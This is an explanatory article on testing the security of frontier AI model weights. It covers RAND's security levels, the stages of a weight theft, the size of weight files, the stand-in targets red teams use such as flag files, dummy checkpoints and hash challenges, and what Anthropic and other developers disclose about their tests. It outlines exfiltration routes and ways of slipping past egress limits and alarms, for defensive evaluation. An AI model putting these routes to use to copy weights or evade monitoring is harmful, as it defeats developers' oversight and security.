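# Stand-in targets in tests of AI model weight security: flags, decoy files and replica environments

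## What would stealing a frontier model's weights involve?

Model weight security is the part of computer security that aims to prevent the theft of trained AI models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, test their defences by authorising people, and lately AI agents, to attack them. These attackers usually target a stand-in, such as a planted file, instead of the real weights. Whether success against a stand-in is evidence about a real theft depends on what a real theft would involve.

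### What a thief gains

A large model's weights are the product of computing power, data and many engineering tricks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that introduced the security levels now common in the field, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid those costs. The report lists only two other things the thief would need: computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. The architecture is probably the smaller obstacle, because it takes up far less space than the weights, many more employees need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

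Much of the appeal of stolen weights to a state is that it could use them quickly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, write that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further for its own purposes) without doing any research first. By contrast, they write, a stolen training method can be useful for several generations of models, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because the weights also reveal some of the methods behind them.

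The developer also can't see how a stolen copy is used. A customer who uses a model through the developer's servers may face refusals, usage monitoring and a closed account, but someone who has the weights faces none of these. In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind both RAND reports, ranks sophisticated state hackers as the top threat and expects AI models to increasingly help weaker attackers.

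### Where the copies sit

Copies of a frontier model's weights exist in many places. During training, the software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. These checkpoints accumulate in storage clusters. Once the model goes into service, each group of inference servers (the machines that answer users' requests) loads a copy from storage into accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the AI chips, and keeps it there while it serves the model. A developer with many customers runs many such copies.

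RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, public service through an API (the interface customers' programs use to reach the model), and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. Security may vary between these environments, and a thief needs only one copy, so RAND treats additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route. The talk *Security*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the weights to be moved back into data centres.

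The copies of the weights used for inference are hard to isolate because the service has to be online. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for them, with data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and strict partitions between systems. These sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software, a drawback for a company selling a fast-changing product.

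### How large the file is

Two numbers settle the size of a weight file, the count of parameters (for this purpose, the individual weights) and the bits that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes) at 16 bits per parameter, 1.05 TB at 8 bits and about 0.53 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but developers often accept this because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

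Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the formula has to be checked against open-weight models, whose weights are available to download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. The formula gives 1.4 TB. The published folder is 1.56 TB, about 11% larger, or nearly 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the gap comes from the number format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to each block of 32 weights and so uses 4.25 bits per weight. The rest probably comes from parameters that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

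DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gives more detail about the precision of its V4 Pro model. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in blocks called experts and only a few experts process each token. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits per parameter and most other parameters at 8. The file is therefore larger than the 0.8 TB of a pure 4-bit copy, and each one per cent of the parameters stored at 8 bits adds 8 gigabytes (GB, a billion bytes). The base version, from before the final rounds of training, is stored mostly at 8 bits and so comes to roughly 1.6 TB.

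| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Precision as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 4 bits for experts, 8 for most of the rest |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 4 bits (1.56 TB published) |

The formula therefore works, with the 4-bit column as a lower bound. At Kimi K3's actual ratio, the worked example would take just under 0.6 TB. The column that applies to a theft depends on which copy the thief finds. A training checkpoint is likely to be at the larger end, while a copy prepared for serving customers may already be at the smaller end.

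### The five stages

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 attack methods as steps towards breaching an organisation's defences, reaching the weights, gaining access to them and exfiltrating them (moving them out of the owner's systems). Using the stolen weights is a fifth stage.

1. Get into the organisation. Entry can be quite mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch for it had come out. Bribery, planted job candidates and tampered supplies are other ways in. A dishonest employee has no need of any of them.

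2. Reach a system that holds weights. An intruder's first foothold is typically some machine of no great interest, with the storage cluster or the inference servers behind further logins. The intruder steals credentials, raises the privileges of an account already taken, or finds a copy that somebody forgot to protect.

3. Read the weights in usable form. Control of a neighbouring machine, or even of an account on the right one, is not yet possession of the file. The developer may encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys elsewhere. In accelerator memory a large model lies in slices across several chips, and a thief needs every slice. Plenty of legitimate users can send the model a prompt and do nothing else. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can make even authorised staff work through narrow interfaces that resist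 copying. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a program is using it, though in mid-2024 it judged the technique not yet ready for production.

4. Move the weights out. Here the size of the file works for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a few documents. The defender can add an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the network in a given time. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful tool that need not hurt legitimate use, and others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to it. The time a theft takes depends on the cap, the speed of the connection and how far the thief can compress the file. A thief with physical access might carry off storage devices and avoid the network altogether.

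5. Run the weights elsewhere. The thief needs enough accelerator memory to hold the model, plus the architecture and software to match. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a model card for a 675-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, shows how far precision matters at this point. At 8 bits that model runs on one server with NVIDIA's H200 or B200 chips. At 4 bits it runs on one server with the older H100 or A100, and at the full 16 bits it needs several servers. The arithmetic is simple enough: eight H100s with 80 GB each hold 640 GB, which is too little for 675 GB of 8-bit weights. The 1.05-trillion-parameter example at 4 bits would just about fit. One server would not support a commercial service, but it would let a state's engineers study the model or put it to work on a few tasks, and finding one is unlikely to stop a state.

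The stages need not come in this order. A thief can copy an encrypted file first and look for the key later, and someone who walks out with a drive containing the weights reaches and moves them in one step. An attacker can also imitate a model without touching the file, by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. RAND includes this technique, distillation, in its list of attacks, but it gives the attacker only a model that behaves somewhat like the original.

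### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources behind a single operation. OC1 is roughly an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and attack infrastructure already in place. It also includes insiders, who have much less money but start with sensitive access. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 is one of the handful of top-priority operations run by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years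 on up to $1 billion. Even an OC4 budget is only about an eighth of GPT-4's reported training cost, so a successful theft looks cheap by comparison.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. A system at SL3 should probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 should probably stop most standard state operations. SL5 is meant for top-tier state attackers, and RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. For each level, RAND gives a benchmark of the measures it estimates are the minimum needed. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL4 also adds hardware-enforced limits on output rate, and SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently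 not possible". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales unchanged in 2026 and warn that the facilities and vetted staff for the equivalent level of protection for research methods could take years to prepare. The upper levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed widely, from the view that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

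Developers assess their security partly through testing. A penetration test is a search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, usually within an agreed scope and a limited time. A red team is a group of people or AI agents that an organisation hires or assigns to attack it as a real adversary would. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for tests of what an insider could do and for an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to the system's design and code. At SL4, RAND adds automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate the weights.

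## Why do testers aim at a stand-in instead of the real weights?

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for attempts to exfiltrate the weights, so a developer and its red team have to agree beforehand on what will count as success. They usually choose a stand-in as the target instead of the real weights file, a practice older than AI.

### From contest flags to agreed objectives

The word "flag" comes from hacking contests known as capture the flag. DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, has held one since 1996. In one common format, each team runs a set of servers, and the organisers keep placing new secret strings of characters on them. A team that breaks into a rival's server copies the string and submits it for points. The string is worthless in itself, but nobody could plausibly guess it, so a team that submits it has almost certainly read it on the rival's server.

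Professional testers adopted the word "flag" and widened its meaning. A penetration test can end with a list of weaknesses, but a red team plays an attacker with a particular goal, and testers began to call that goal a flag. Some flags are still planted strings, while others are actions, such as gaining control of a payment system.

Financial regulators have published detailed rules on this. The European Central Bank (ECB) introduced TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red teaming) in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. Under the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a bank or similar firm has testers attack its live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small "control team" inside the firm knows about the test. The control team sets at least one flag for each system in scope. The ECB defines a flag as "essentially the objective that the [red team testers] must strive to achieve". Its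 examples are compromising a system's confidentiality (reading data one should not see), integrity (altering data) or availability (interrupting the service).

In its *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), the ECB asks the firm to write down, for each flag, "what has to happen for the flag to be considered to be reached". The ECB does not keep a standard list of accepted proof. Both worked examples concern SWIFT, the network through which banks exchange payment messages. For the network infrastructure, testers have to demonstrate "the ability to disrupt" it and so cause delays or outages. For the gateway, they have to demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts. Testers can therefore meet the first test without causing an outage, but the second, read literally, requires them to change the accounts. In an older ECB template, *TIBER-EU* (2020), the proof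 also depended on whether confidentiality, integrity or availability was at stake. Stealing weights is a breach of confidentiality, which neither SWIFT example covers, so an AI developer who borrowed the method would have to write its own test of success.

In a bank, the flag is often the valuable thing itself. The Dutch central bank's template, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2026), uses "crown jewels" as another name for flags and has a column for the objective that would demonstrate compromise. EU law has since adopted the practice for financial firms that must undergo these tests. The legal text (reproduced by Springlex, 2025) requires a preliminary description of the flags for each system in scope, and adds authenticity to the three properties.

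The Bank of England has run its own scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Under the current (2024) edition of *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a separate company studies who might target the firm and what they would be after, and those goals become the flags. The firm and its regulator also agree on a list of "compromise actions" for the testers to attempt. Like TIBER-EU, CBEST has no general rule on evidence, but the test plan must state the success criteria or expected result for each step of the attack.

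In these schemes, a red team that "captured the flag" may have had help. Testers who get stuck can ask for a leg-up, such as an account or a connection to the internal network, because a real attacker would have more time and fewer legal limits. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flag or switch off security controls, and it requires the testers' final report to list every leg-up granted. Without that list, a reader can't tell which stages the testers completed unaided.

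The other is that testers may stop early. For destructive scenarios that a CBEST test can't carry out, the Bank of England lets testers stop once they are in a position to do the damage. It concedes that this does not have the same impact as a full test. At the end, testers also give their opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources, so the scheme already replaces some final steps with expert judgement.

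The ECB's rules allow the same gap in a theft scenario. Its test plans have three phases, "in, through and out", where "out" refers to the testers withdrawing from the systems, not to data leaving the building. The testers carry out their objectives in the "through" phase, so a flag that requires only access to data would let them complete all three phases without moving any of it. CBEST's minimum criteria come closer to testing exfiltration, because the scenarios have to assess the points where traffic enters and leaves the network.

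### Why the real file stays where it is

Central banks wrote these schemes for financial firms. The ECB says that other sectors can use TIBER-EU, but neither scheme binds an AI developer as such. A bank can also usually reverse a payment that a tester diverts, whereas a developer has no way to get back a weight file that somebody copies from the tester.

That risk is the strongest reason for using a stand-in. To receive the weights, the red team needs its own servers outside the defences it is testing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has testers tell the firm where their infrastructure is, what protects it and how they will secure data while taking it out. They also have to delete the firm's sensitive material, but only after finishing their final reports. On the ECB's timetable, a file taken at the start of a 12-week test could stay on the testers' machines for 16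 weeks, since the report is due four weeks after the attack ends, or for 22 weeks if disposal waits for the exercise in which testers and defenders replay the attack together, as the ECB prefers.

Red-team firms are attractive targets. In December 2020 the American security company FireEye disclosed that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used on clients. A firm holding a frontier model's weights would be a far more attractive target. The ECB wants contracts to hold testers to security standards at least as strict as the client's. That is demanding but feasible for a bank, but a developer aiming at SL4 would have to find a consultancy that is itself at SL4, and there can't be many. Even if the testers delete the weights afterwards, they can't prove that nobody copied them first.

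Liability for a test on the real weights could be hard to agree on. The ECB's list of contract terms includes indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), a clause on data destruction, a duty to report breaches, and a list of forbidden acts. These terms work when a court can put a price on the loss. The harm from a state or criminal group holding the weights could far exceed what the model cost to train, so a consultancy would have good reason to refuse unlimited liability, and a developer to refuse a low cap. Permission is also a problem, because many developers rent their computing from cloud companies, which own the machines and have their own rules about attacks on them. The ECB recommends that firms write testing rights into their supplier contracts, and the Bank of England warns testers that they need permission for the systems in scope to avoid breaking Britain's Computer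 Misuse Act.

For a few months in 2025, export law looked as if it would add a serious obstacle to testing on real weights. In January, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added an entry to the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the licence requirement never took practical effect. The department promised a formal notice and a replacement later.

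So 4E091 explains little about why testers avoid real weights today. Sanctions and general export rules still affect where a red team keeps its servers and who works on them, and a future rule could bring the control back, so a cautious lawyer would still prefer that testers target a file of random numbers. But this is a weak reason when the developer, the testers and the servers are all in one country.

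Risk to live services is only a limited reason to use a stand-in. The ECB warns that testing on production systems can cause outages, crashes, and lost, altered or disclosed data, yet it still requires tests on those systems. It manages the risk by letting the control team halt the test at any time, and an AI developer could do the same. Most of the danger comes from particular acts. Pulling terabytes out of a storage cluster could slow a training run, and tampering with an inference server to read its memory could crash it while customers are using the model. A developer might reasonably forbid those acts and still let testers attack the production network.

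The weights file is also large, so moving it means someone has to receive and store the data, pay for the traffic, and wait. A 12-week test can't reproduce an attacker who sends the weights out slowly over a year. But size is more a reason to skip testing the transfer than to avoid the real weights, since a full-size dummy is just as slow to move. It has probably led some tests to end at proof of access when a harmless dummy could have been moved safely.

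The objections to a real copy apply once the weights leave the developer's systems, so a developer could still let testers reach the real file and prove that they could read it, as long as the weights stay on those systems.

### What testers use in its place

A planted flag file is the stand-in most like the contest string. The control team generates a random string, saves it in a small file and tells the red team to find it and report the string. What this tests depends on where the file is. If it is in the same storage system as the checkpoints, under the same access rules and encryption, reading it is about as hard as reading a checkpoint. If it was put in an engineer's home folder for convenience, the red team can succeed without facing the protections on the checkpoints.

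A small canary object goes one stage further, because the red team has to take it out. It is a harmless file, perhaps a few megabytes, with unique content that the developer can recognise wherever it turns up. Testers succeed when a copy arrives on a server outside the developer's network. This shows that a route out exists. It says little about bulk transfer, since a few megabytes look much like ordinary traffic. (Security staff also use "canary" for a tripwire, a different thing that comes up below.)

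A dummy checkpoint has the size and format of real weights. For the 1.05-trillion-parameter example at 16 bits, the control team would fill 2.1 TB with random numbers and split it into the same pieces as a real checkpoint. The testers succeed if the complete file arrives outside, which the two sides can confirm by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a single bit of the data changes. Requiring an exact match makes the test harder than a real theft, because a thief could cut real weights from 16 bits to 4 and move a quarter of the data. An open-weight model avoids this problem, because the testers can compress it and then show that it still runs.

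Proof of read access uses the real weights and leaves them in place. It can work as a challenge:

1. The testers tell the control team that they can read a particular checkpoint.
2. The control team picks a block of the file at random, say one megabyte starting at a certain position, and names it.
3. The testers read the block, compute its hash on the developer's own machine and report the result, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 method.
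4. The control team computes the same hash from its own copy and compares.

The control team has to choose the block after the testers make their claim, so that the testers can't prepare the answer in advance. It should ask for the hash of a block rather than of the whole file, because storage systems often keep a whole-file checksum in the file's metadata, which an account may be able to see without permission to open the file. If the stored file is encrypted, the hash has to come from the decrypted block, because a hash of the encrypted data would show only that the testers can read scrambled data.

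Testers who can read only part of the file may still pass a single challenge, so the control team should issue several. If testers can read a fraction *f* of the weights, their chance of passing *k* random challenges is *f* to the power *k*. Testers who can read half the file pass ten challenges about once in a thousand attempts. The control team needs more challenges as *f* approaches 1. If a model is split equally across eight chips and the testers control seven, they would pass ten challenges 26% of the time and thirty challenges about 2% of the time, though they could not run the model without the eighth slice.

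Screenshots and credentials are easier to provide as evidence, such as a listing of the checkpoint folder or an access key for the storage account. But permission to list files is often separate from permission to read them, and a key may work only from certain machines or with a second approval. A control team that accepts a credential as the flag should at least try it from where the testers were.

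A replica environment replaces the systems around the weights as well as the weights themselves. The developer or an outside evaluator builds a separate copy or simulation of those systems and puts a dummy file or a flag inside. Attackers can then do things that nobody would allow in production, such as crashing servers, moving large files and trying again from the beginning. The value of the results depends on how closely the replica matches the real network. An attack is easier if no staff are reading alerts, and harder if there are no leftover accounts from old projects and no ordinary traffic to hide in.

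The table compares these stand-ins across the five stages of a theft. Its entries apply to tests where the testers start outside the organisation and get no leg-ups, and where the planted object has the same protections as the weights.

| Stand-in | 1. Get in | 2. Reach the system | 3. Read the weights | 4. Move them out | 5. Run them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag file | Yes | Yes | Partly: a small file under the same rules | No | No |
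| Small canary object | Yes | Yes | Partly: a small file under the same rules | Partly: the route, without the volume | No |
| Dummy checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes, for stored copies | Yes, at full size | Only if it is a working model |
| Hash of a requested block | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the blocks sampled | No | No |
| Screenshot or credential | Yes | Yes | Partly: access that may or may not allow reading | No | No |
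| Replica environment | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, if the replica includes the network's exits | Only with a working model inside |

These answers depend on the test's assumptions. A leg-up that gives the testers an employee's account turns the first "yes" into a "no". If the dummy lacks the encryption that protects real checkpoints, the third column no longer holds either. A file planted in storage tests only one route to the weights. To test theft from accelerator memory, the developer would have to load the dummy onto an inference server, where random weights would run normally but produce gibberish.

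The gaps in the fourth column matter more than the empty last column. The transfer is the developer's last chance to stop a theft over its own network, and once a thief runs the weights on its own hardware, the developer has no defences left to test. A planted flag, a hash or a credential can't test the transfer at all. Only the dummy checkpoint tests it at full size on the real network, and it is the most expensive to use.

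### Decoys, which defenders want found

Defenders also plant false assets to catch real intruders. In a well-known early case, Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed in 1986 that an intruder was using the laboratory's machines to look for military information. Tracing the connection took longer than the intruder usually stayed, so in early 1987 Stoll filled an account with invented documents about a missile-defence network. The intruder spent long enough downloading them for the telephone companies to trace the line to Germany.

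A modern decoy usually works as an alarm. It might be a file named like the checkpoint of an unreleased model, or a password left in a folder where an intruder would search. No employee or program has any reason to touch it, so any access is suspicious and false alarms are rare. Theft of the real weights is harder to detect this way because inference servers load them many times a day, and a thief's read can look much like another load.

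Decoys and test flags therefore need to be set up differently. Defenders make a decoy attractive and fairly easy to reach, because they learn nothing until someone touches it. A flag should be exactly as hard to reach and as closely watched as the weights it represents. A decoy works when it exposes an intruder, whereas a red team succeeds when it gets the flag, ideally unnoticed.

Developers may want to use one fake checkpoint both as the red team's target and as a trap for real thieves, since it takes effort to build and is already in place. This would most likely make detection look better than it is. If the fake sounds an alarm whenever anyone reads it and the real checkpoints don't, the defenders could catch the red team within minutes and report that they would have caught a weight thief, even though they have tested only the alarm on the fake.

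A test with a stand-in can also make the defences look worse than they are. The control team tells testers which object is their flag, so they can go straight to it and leave other tempting files alone. A real intruder doesn't know which file is the right one and may open several decoys before finding it.

A dual-purpose file also makes it unclear who set it off. Security staff who know that the file belongs to a test may blame the red team for an alert that a real intruder caused. The ECB guards against a version of this mistake by having testers give the control team their domain names, file hashes and other identifying details in advance, as far as possible, so that the team can tell the test from a real attack. This helps only if someone in the control team sees the alert and checks it against those details.

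The simplest remedy is to keep the flag and the decoys separate. The flag gets the same monitoring as the weights and no extra alarm, the decoys stay where they were before the test, and the testers don't learn where they are. If the red team trips a decoy on its way to the flag, that fairly counts as a detection by the defenders, and the control team can record it and decide whether to let the test continue. After the test, the developer can turn the flag into a decoy, but it should rename and move the file first, since the testers and everyone who has read their report know what it is.

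## What have AI developers said about how they test weight security?

To judge a test of weight security, an outsider needs to know who attacked, what they tried to reach, whether they moved any data out, and whether the defenders noticed. This section starts with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it has written about its weight security since 2023.

### What Anthropic promised to test

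Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. For models at the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the first version (Anthropic, 2023) aimed to make weight theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. Its early ASL-3 requirements also called for a dedicated security red team, with continuing access to designs and code, to help test for insider threats.

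Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, which includes the non-binding ASL-3 plans it published in October 2024. Anthropic planned to have a range of outside red teams and penetration testers simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through tampered software. It also planned to plant fake model weights as decoys, but didn't mention in these plans using them as a target for the red teams.

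Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 14 May 2025, requires the company to develop plans for auditing its security. The company expects these plans to include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by renowned red-teamers who have done well in competitions. This requirement describes the attackers but does not answer the other three questions. A red team could satisfy it by taking over one engineer's laptop or by copying a 2 TB dummy checkpoint to its own servers.

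The same version requires defences that make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that run broad, untargeted attacks. The scope excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

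Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It widened this exclusion in version 2.2 of its policy, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders who start with sensitive access, so ASL-3 is less demanding than RAND's SL3 on this point. A red team that starts with the account of an engineer who can request access to the weights is therefore simulating an attacker that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop under ASL-3.

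### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, covering an attack from first entry to final extraction. It called its "preliminary" limits on outbound traffic the most unusual of these controls, but did not describe any test of those limits.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the launch, gives more detail. Anthropic groups attacks into six categories. Four are ways in (employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins and cloud services), and the other two are raising an account's privileges and taking data out. Anthropic says that it used red team exercises to simulate attacks and find gaps in its controls, and that outside penetration testers and red-teamers probe its systems for weaknesses that could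 compromise the protection of the weights. It doesn't name the testers or say what they were trying to reach, whether any exercise got as far as taking data out, how much data any exercise moved, or how often the defenders noticed.

The closest thing to a result is a remark that outside audits of the early ASL-3 design led to "important suggestions" for improving it. The remark is useful, but reviewers can suggest improvements to a design without attacking anything.

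In May 2025, Anthropic said it expected to reach, "over time", traffic limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights out before being detected. It didn't claim that its limits were already that low, and a red team that tried to send out a full-size dummy then might well have succeeded.

Security teams have a good reason to keep some test results private, since publishing a gap in monitoring helps the next attacker. But in the same report, Anthropic says much more about its tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It paid outside researchers to look for jailbreaks, names HackerOne as the company that ran the programme with it, and says the researchers worked from a set of test queries. It also reports that its red-teaming identified a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had found remedies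 for them. Readers learn who attacked the model, what counted as success and roughly how the tests went, but not how to jailbreak the model.

Network weaknesses may take longer to fix than jailbreaks, so more caution about disclosing them is reasonable. Anthropic could still say with little risk that a red team's target was, for instance, a dummy checkpoint of a certain size. Disclosing whether the defenders noticed the red team is more sensitive, at least until they have fixed whatever they missed.

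The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls but does not describe a test. The list still helps in judging what a test would have to cover. Two of the controls act on the last step of a theft, by limiting traffic and by stopping anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. A red team whose flag was a planted string could succeed without encountering either one. Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. If that control works, a stolen key is weak evidence that the testers could have read the weights.

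The appendix also describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", a rare indication of size from a closed developer. Anthropic says there that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against states with previously unknown exploits, would take security investments beyond what it has achieved. Anthropic withholds some details, including part of a note on the rule that a second employee must approve access to weights.

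Anthropic published a later risk report in August 2026, which also has a weight security appendix. The report covers events up to 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Another blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls offensive cyber capability the main reason for changes across the report, including that appendix, even though cyberattacks aren't one of the four threats the policy formally covers.

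### What changed in the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, because it had come to think the old lists of required controls were too rigid. The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no counterpart to the audit clause, with its vague requirement for renowned outsiders to attack the company's network. Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or something equally strong, but the red-teaming it describes targets jailbreaks and its methods for auditing the models' behaviour.

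Anthropic now puts its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists preventing the theft of its models under security. Anthropic's policy describes the roadmap's goals as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* include "world-class internal red-teaming", but that goal concerned safeguards against misuse of the models.

Two parts of the new policy could still lead to disclosure of test results. Each risk report has to describe the company's security measures "along with discussion of their effectiveness", which would naturally include tests. Outside reviewers may also get to read a nearly unredacted risk report. Anthropic must arrange such a review when the report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out a lot. It must also arrange one, which may stay private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit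 Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, asks for it. The reviewers need expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into networks. Their job is to assess what Anthropic wrote, so they could say that the evidence on weight security is thin but wouldn't produce new evidence.

The table sets out how five of Anthropic's documents answer the four questions.

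| Document | Who attacks | Target | Data moved out | Noticed by defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 plans, October 2024 | Outside red teams and penetration testers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, May 2025 | Renowned independent red-teamers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Unnamed outside testers, plus red team exercises | Weaknesses that could compromise weight protection | Not given | Not given |
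| Anthropic's risk report, weight security appendix, February 2026 | No test described | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, main text, July 2026 | No test of weight security required | None | None | None |

### Other developers and outside standards

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, an American security firm, was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. Production is the most relevant to weight security because it holds the copies of the weights that serve customers, but an attack on production can target anything from an administrator's account to the weights themselves. OpenAI has also had its models attack replicas of its infrastructure.

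In a 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI wrote that it had commissioned penetration tests from outside consultancies and had its own red team. It also wrote that its research environment allows outbound traffic only to approved destinations. That control needs a different test from Anthropic's traffic limits. Testers have to find an approved destination that they can use, and a single small canary file arriving outside would prove that they had. To test a limit on volume, they have to try to move a lot of data.

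The other large developers have mostly described the attackers that their defences should withstand. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to recommend protections, and it recommends stronger ones as models become able to speed up AI research. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models against hacking and exfiltration as far as technology and commercial practice allow. xAI has gone further, claiming that its security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. This is a prediction about the outcome of an attack, so its reliability depends on the testing behind it.

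Among outside standards, RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses the last step of a theft most directly because it includes exfiltration attempts. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Developers who followed the benchmark closely would run exfiltration tests. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendation on its own, and "roughly" gives developers plenty of room to depart from the benchmark.

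The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 for meeting the duties in the EU's AI Act, also has a chapter on security. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop. The listed measures include outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. Like the audit clause in Anthropic's old policy, the code calls for developers to have people attack their systems, and how much these tests show depends largely on what the developer asks the attackers to reach.

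### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version of the argument a month or two before. He starts by reasoning that because Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its weights can be no safer than those companies' data centres.

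1. Version 2.2 of the policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for teams at the cloud companies.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of the companies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.
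4. A competent team with that access could read the weights out of a running machine. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what it would take to prevent this, and Habryka thought most of the measures weren't yet standard practice.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He didn't call Anthropic reckless, but he objected that the policy promised something he thought the company couldn't deliver.

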